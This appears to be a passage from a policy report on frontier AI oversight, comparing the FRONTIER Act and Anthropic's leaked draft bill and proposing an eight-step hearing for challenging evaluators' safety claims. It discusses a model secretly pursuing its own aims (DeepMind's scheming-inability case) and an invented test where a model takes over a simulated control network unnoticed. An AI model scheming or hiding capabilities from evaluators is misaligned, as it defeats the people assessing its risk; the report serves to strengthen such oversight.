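King points out two other gaps. A company that spent well over $10 billion on research but had no revenue yet would not need an IVO, because the requirement covers only companies with both high spending and high revenue. The Under Secretary could also raise the computing threshold that defines a frontier model but never lower it, even if developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing. In either case there might be no independent report to question.

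### Anthropic's draft: the government must persuade a court

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Its harm thresholds are much like the FRONTIER Act's, but the Commerce Department could not stop a model on its own authority. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the department would have to petition a federal court and show that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

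This hearing is much better than the FRONTIER Act's for a developer accused of having a dangerous model. The judge doesn't work for the Commerce Secretary, and lawyers in federal court can usually summon and cross-examine witnesses. But judges often rely on written statements in urgent cases, so the evaluators might not testify at first.

A court petition, however, would generally leave the model in use until the judge ruled, whereas the FRONTIER Act stops it before the hearing. If the IVO is right about an imminent attack, even a fast court could be too slow. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June, Anthropic (2026) had suggested temporary restrictions for imminent risks, which would end after a set period unless a court upheld them. This would combine the speed of an emergency order with review by an independent judge, and it seems better than either bill's approach.

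Safety advocates objected to the leaked draft. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said on social media that it made him "viscerally angry". He noted that the judge must weigh how blocking a model would harm the developer, users and the public, but is not told to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. The draft's proceedings would therefore favour developers more than the FRONTIER Act's do. The draft also lets evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. Bullock had called the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", King reports.

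Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft translated the company's framework into legislative language and was shared with a few congressional offices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes and rejects this explanation, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is showing what it would settle for. Cimino called the wording that overrides state laws "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

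Neither bill provides a hearing on reassuring results. Anthropic's framework comes a little closer by having an independent evaluator read the developer's risk report, question the developer, and publish any disagreement with the report's main claims. It also suggests that an agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, so that developers couldn't choose lenient ones. No one would question the evaluator's conclusions, but someone outside the company would have a duty to criticize a favourable report.

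### Why developers distrust the Commerce Department

Anthropic had a recent reason to prefer a judge. In June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get government approval before foreign nationals could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export control law. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, both sceptical of AI regulation, warned that "arbitrary, unexplained" use of this power would make companies slow down new models, according to R Street's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation*.

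The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this complaint. It would make section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order under that section would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. But this exclusivity would cover only actions taken wholly or substantially because of such a risk, so an official who justified a restriction on technology-transfer grounds might still avoid the hearing.

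Disagreement over the department's power has apparently delayed a Senate bill as well. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to ...*, relaying a Punchbowl report, attributes the delay to disagreements with Anthropic, which objected to giving the department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

Federal testing raises a related problem because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which develops tests for advanced models, is part of the Commerce Department. In June a House committee approved a separate bill by Obernolte to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). King wants Congress to fund the centre generously and leave enforcement to other officials. That division is sensible, but those officials would include the Commerce Secretary. If the centre's scientists prepared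 the technical assessment behind an emergency order, they would be working for the Secretary who wanted to issue it, and a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary would judge their work. Obernolte's bill would make the centre more secure, but its scientists would still work for the Secretary. Developers would have reason to ask at a hearing whether anyone had pressed the scientists for a particular answer, and so would the public if the centre cleared a model that the administration favoured.

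An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary federal review of AI models that uses a classified benchmark. Secrecy keeps test questions about weapons away from attackers and out of training data. But engineers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by reading its tests, and few outsiders could do that with a classified benchmark. A developer might not learn why it did badly, or could cite a good result that almost nobody can check. A company that expected a bad result could also decline to take part, since the review is voluntary.

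The classified benchmark would be hard to use in the FRONTIER Act's hearing, because the Secretary must give the developer everything the order relied on and the bill makes no exception for classified material. If the department based an order on the benchmark, it would have to reveal some of the benchmark, perhaps to lawyers and experts with security clearances, or find other evidence. If the benchmark had instead shown that the model was safe, the department could keep it secret and no developer would have reason to object.

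## A procedure for questioning AI evaluators on demand

Under both the EU's procedure and the FRONTIER Act, a developer can answer an accusation, but nobody has to defend a report that finds a model safe. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to proposing a live examination of such claims. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Clymer and colleagues recommend that regulators read it alongside a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous, putting the system "on trial". They want several rounds of argument and discussion in person, as at an FDA advisory committee. They also suggest that regulators fund the outside experts, so that at least as much skilled effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case.

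The proposal doesn't specify which records these experts would see, or whether the people who ran the tests would have to answer their questions. A later review of a real safety case suggests that both matter. DeepMind had argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because this would require both exceptional stealth and awareness of its own situation, and the model lacked at least one of them. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, replied that severe harm need not involve stealth. For example, a single faulty update from CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024. The six reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and spent part of their time filling gaps in what it had published. They write that with a closer exchange, they could have rejected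 the case early and asked for the missing material.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors interview staff and that companies get a structured chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) would place evaluators inside a developer's offices, where they could question employees directly and learn things nobody had written down. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists "structurally adversarial arrangements" between model builders and independent evaluators as a subject for further research.

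No published proposal seems to cover everything from the first demand for a hearing to the final remedy. The procedure below was therefore assembled for this report from these ideas and the notice-and-demand rules of American courts.

### Eight steps in five weeks

1. The developer files its evaluation report with a notice. The notice lists each safety claim, the assumptions behind it, and the people who designed, ran, graded and analysed the tests and signed the conclusion.
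2. The regulator's technical staff, a licensed evaluator, or a current or former employee of the developer can demand a hearing within five working days. The demand must name a claim, describe a suspected fault and explain how that fault could change the regulator's decision. If nobody makes a demand, the written report stands.
3. The regulator appoints a challenger with no financial ties to the developer and pays the same fee whatever the outcome.
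4. By day 10 the developer hands over the raw record for the disputed claim, including every discarded or regraded run and earlier drafts of the conclusion. If it objects to a request, a neutral official decides within two days.
5. The challenger chooses the witnesses, who should between them know each disputed step at first hand. The developer can add an expert of its own on questions of method.
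6. The hearing takes place by day 20 and lasts at most two days. The official who will write the decision chairs it, and moves to a closed session for details that could help an attacker.
7. The regulator records the hearing and makes a transcript. Witnesses can correct their answers afterwards, but the original answers stay in the transcript.
8. By day 25 the official decides whether the claim stands. If it doesn't, the developer must withdraw it, narrow it to what the tests support, or carry out a new test.

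Requiring a reason should prevent the automatic demands that wasted so much of analysts' time in Virginia. But a smoothly written report may give nobody a reason to suspect it, so the regulator should also examine a few reports picked at random each year.

Employees must be able to make demands confidentially, or they won't use their right to do so. Rival companies have no such right, but they could still pass information to the regulator's staff.

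The official should write the narrowed claim, with comments from the developer and the challenger. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), which proposes a method for restricting safety claims to what the tests support, warns that such a method could become "compliance theatre" if the developer sets the terms.

A regulator would need new legal powers to use this procedure, because neither the EU's rules on AI models nor the FRONTIER Act expressly lets officials summon a developer's engineers.

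### Questioning the report of 300 failures

Suppose again that an invented report says a model failed all 300 attempts to take over a simulated industrial control network, but this time the list of runs has exactly 300 entries. A member of the regulator's staff demands a hearing because the report mentions no crashes, although other developers using the same software usually lose about one run in ten to them.

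The challenger finds that 40 of the 300 runs stopped early because the software crashed, and that the grader marked all 40 as failures. The test operator confirms this. Only 260 attempts then count, and the upper bound on the model's success rate becomes

1 − 0.05^(1/260) ≈ 0.0115, or about 1.15%.

The bound was 1% before, so this correction alone would hardly have justified a hearing.

The challenger then asks whether anyone read the transcripts of the 40 runs. The operator and the analyst had each left that to the other. When they look, they find that in one run the model took control of the network shortly before the crash. The grader checked the network only after each run had ended, and by then the simulation was no longer working. With one success in 300 attempts, the upper bound is the value of p at which one success or none would turn up 5% of the time:

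(1 − p)^300 + 300p(1 − p)^299 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.016, or about 1.6%.

Leaving out the other 39 crashed runs would raise the bound to about 1.8%. That is still low, but the developer has to withdraw the claim that the model "failed every time". The regulator also learns that the model can carry out the attack, and has a transcript of how it did so.

A careful reader with the full record could have found the first two faults without a witness, but not the third. According to the report, each run had a limit of 50 actions, and the challenger asks the operator who chose that number and why. The operator answers that the team copied it from tests of an older model, that many runs were still making progress when they reached it, and that a request for a longer limit came too late for the release date. Of these facts, only the progress is in the logs, and nobody had been looking for it.

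Correcting the arithmetic cannot account for this **weak elicitation**. Suppose the model succeeds in 0.3% of runs with 50 actions and in 20% of runs with 500. It would fail all 300 short attempts about 41% of the time (0.997^300 ≈ 0.41), even though an attacker who allowed 500 actions would succeed one time in five. The upper bounds of 1%, 1.15% and 1.6% apply only to attempts limited to 50 actions.

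Evaluators often assume that a model lacks an ability if they can't get it to perform the task. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulation should make developers identify and justify such assumptions. The challenger can ask two more questions, based on Clymer and colleagues' account of how to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. First, did the team train the model further on human demonstrations of the attack? Clymer and colleagues call this the current gold standard. Second, how did the model do on easier versions of the task? If it completed every stage but the last, the margin of safety is small.

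The operator's answers don't prove that a longer limit would matter, so the right remedy is a new test, which can start small. If the model succeeds in 20% of runs with 500 actions, 14 runs would have about a 96% chance of including at least one success. If all 14 fail, however, the upper bound on its success rate is still 19%, and the developer would need a few hundred runs to support anything like its original claim. Until then, the official would narrow the claim to one success in 300 attempts of up to 50 actions each.

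Some real claims depend even more on people. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff when it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the work of its entry-level researchers. Rerunning a test cannot check a survey like that, but a challenger could ask who chose the 16, what they had used the model for, and whether they knew which answer would be convenient for the company.

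### A rough yearly cost

The working time that hearings would take each year is roughly

reports × share demanded × (witnesses × hours each + challenger's hours).

Nobody has published figures for the hours an AI evaluator would need to prepare and testify, so most of the inputs below are guesses. The number of reports is based on each developer filing one for every major model. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between releases at leading labs at about two months, or six releases a year.

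| | Low case | High case | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a year | 30 | 60 | Assumes five or ten developers with six releases each |
| Share demanded, including random picks | 10% | 50% | Assumption |
| Witnesses per hearing | 2 | 5 | Assumption: one disputed step, or all five roles behind a report |
| Hours per witness | 10 | 40 | Assumption: mostly preparation |
| Challenger's hours | 80 | 640 | Low: assumes two people for a week. High: the four person-months that Barrett and colleagues spent, at 160 hours a month |
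| Total hours a year | 300 | 25,200 | Calculated |

In the low case, 30 × 0.10 × (2 × 10 + 80) = 300 hours, or less than a fifth of one person's working year. In the high case, 60 × 0.50 × (5 × 40 + 640) = 25,200 hours, or about 16 people working full time. At an assumed $300 an hour, the annual cost ranges from $90,000 to about $7.6 million.

That range is too wide for a budget, but in both cases the challenger accounts for at least three-quarters of the hours. In the high case, calling two witnesses instead of five would save only 14%, whereas examining 10% of reports instead of half would save 80%. The cost therefore depends much more on who can demand a hearing, and for what reason, than on how long the hearing lasts.

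The experience of evaluators who have worked inside AI companies suggests that the low case is a little optimistic. Charnock and colleagues report that one METR employee spent three weeks, or about 120 hours, at Anthropic testing part of its system for monitoring AI agents. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI, they planned two days on site and needed six, partly to clarify questions left over from earlier versions of their report.

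The estimate leaves out lawyers, the regulator's officials, the computing for new tests, and any delay to a release. Lawyers alone could double a developer's share if several of them prepare each witness.

### Objections and replies

**A skilled speaker may win even when wrong.** A confident witness can make a bad test seem sound, and a clever challenger can make a good one seem careless. Research on debate between AI models offers some reassurance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged whether a factual claim was true. Some heard two AI models argue opposite sides over three rounds and could question either model. Others heard a single model argue for a side the researchers had assigned it. Debate helped people judge the claims. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) also supports debate.

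The comparison with a single adviser is the relevant one, because a regulator who has only the developer's report is in that position. But the debaters in the 2025 experiment could cite reference sources, which an engineer recalling a test from memory can't do. An official should therefore be slow to reject a claim because a witness performed poorly, and should prefer to order a new test when the record can't confirm an answer.

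More troublingly, staff may write less candidly once they know that a challenger may read their notes, which would leave the challenger with less evidence. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, give several reasons why employees hold back from outside reviewers, including fear of retaliation, loyalty to colleagues and worry about breaking confidentiality agreements. Charnock and colleagues add that employees might move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see.

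Software can log every run automatically, so the list of runs should stay complete, but people may keep fewer notes and drafts. Limiting disclosure to the disputed claim would help, as would private interviews and legal protection for people who speak up. The prospect of questioning may also improve evaluators' work, since Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees did better work when they expected an audit. These points only partly answer the objection, so a regulator should watch for records becoming less detailed after the first few hearings.

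**Good challengers are scarce.** Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small, with many social and professional ties to the companies' staff. Physics has had the same difficulty. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses fears that CERN's Large Hadron Collider could create a planet-destroying black hole, and observes that the people able to judge the safety of such an experiment are often involved in it. The high case above would require 19,200 hours of challengers' time a year, or 12 experts working full time.

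Not every challenger has to be an AI evaluator, however. A specialist in industrial control systems could question the invented network, and a statistician could question the count. Some of the reviewers who found faults in DeepMind's safety case had never worked on a safety case before. A regulator with few challengers could also hold fewer hearings, starting with the claims that matter most to its decisions.

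**Hearings could delay releases.** Five weeks is more than half the usual gap between models. A developer can avoid much of the wait by filing its report when testing ends instead of on the day of release. If the law allows release without approval, the hearing can continue afterward. A deadline also protects the developer. If the official has not decided by day 25, the claim should stand, with a public note that it is disputed.

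The worry about **leaked secrets** is reasonable, because each additional person with access adds some risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. To reduce the risk, challengers could read the record on the developer's premises without taking any material away. The transcript of a closed session might explain in plain language how an attack works, so it needs as much protection as the record.

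Legal liability may do more than secrecy to keep witnesses quiet. If an engineer admits that the team knew about a danger and did nothing, someone harmed by the model could use the answer to prove negligence. Charnock and colleagues warn that documents may also become subject to compelled disclosure once a company shares them. Lawyers would probably advise witnesses to say as little as possible.

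*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues from the experience of nuclear energy, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity that transparency reduces the liability of responsible developers. That may be true over the years, but it does little to reassure a witness with something awkward to admit. A law could bar people from using a witness's truthful answers in a lawsuit against the witness or the developer, but still let them obtain and use the underlying documents. The protection should not cover lies, and even then it would deprive victims of some evidence, which is a real drawback.

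### Repeat tests, audit cards and a second panel

Repeating the test would avoid most of these problems, but the kind of repeat matters. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which check the developer's own work and can include replication, from robustness assessments, in which outsiders apply their own methods. A replication of the invented test would keep the limit of 50 actions, while a robustness assessment might well allow more and reveal the model's ability without questioning anyone. A robustness assessment is the better check on weak elicitation when a regulator can afford it, though it wouldn't reveal that the developer's team had asked for more time.

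Either kind of test is easier when developers disclose more. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the least reproducible, because developers routinely withhold the material others would need to check them. They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to require better disclosure.

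**Audit cards** are much cheaper. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form on which evaluators give their justifications, assumptions and limitations. They also state who did the evaluation, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The researchers scored 20 reports published between 2023 and early 2025 on a scale from 0 (no information on a topic) to 2 (comprehensive information). The reports averaged 1.15 for their description of methods, but only 0.56 for assumptions, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were selected and paid.

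Reporting may have improved since then, particularly under the European code. The developer in the invented case would at least have had to justify its limit of 50 actions on a card, and doing so might have prompted somebody to change it. But a high score shows only that a report covers a topic. Under the researchers' rules, a report can get full marks for review by openly explaining why nobody reviewed it. The team also couldn't have put the overlooked success on a card, because nobody knew about it. A regulator should require cards from everyone and treat a vague or missing entry as a good reason to demand a hearing.

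Kalkar and colleagues propose two new bodies for disputes between companies and IVOs. One, an arbitration authority, would rule on access. If a company refused an evaluator's request for information, it would have to suggest an alternative, and the authority's decision would be final and legally binding. The evaluator could still report that the evidence was insufficient, so a company couldn't secure a pass by withholding it. A permanent body like this would settle arguments over the raw record better than an official picked for each case, because it would build up consistent rules.

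The other body, a **skilled IVO panel**, would consist of one or more evaluators who had no part in the original work. It would review disputed findings and could also carry out an additional assessment. A reserve fund would pay for the assessment, and neither the companies that contribute to the fund nor the original evaluators could veto it. The panel is modeled on a British system in which the Financial Conduct Authority can require an independent expert to review a bank or other regulated firm. A panel with its own computers would be more useful than a day of testimony for checking the number of actions in the invented test.

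But the panel would have no duty to argue against a finding, and the proposal doesn't provide for it to question the original evaluators live. The disputes that Kalkar and colleagues describe also begin when a company objects to a finding, and no company would object to a finding that its model is safe. Their oversight body might still catch a mistaken finding of safety, because it would check the quality of some evaluations, including random ones and those that had drawn credible complaints.

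The two approaches would work well together. A regulator could appoint a skilled panel as the challenger, let its own staff and the developer's employees demand a review of a favourable finding, and give the panel the power to summon witnesses. But most of the supporting bodies in Kalkar and colleagues' plan don't exist yet, so a regulator could appoint a single challenger much sooner. Neither arrangement would remove the need for blind tests that use a planted ability.
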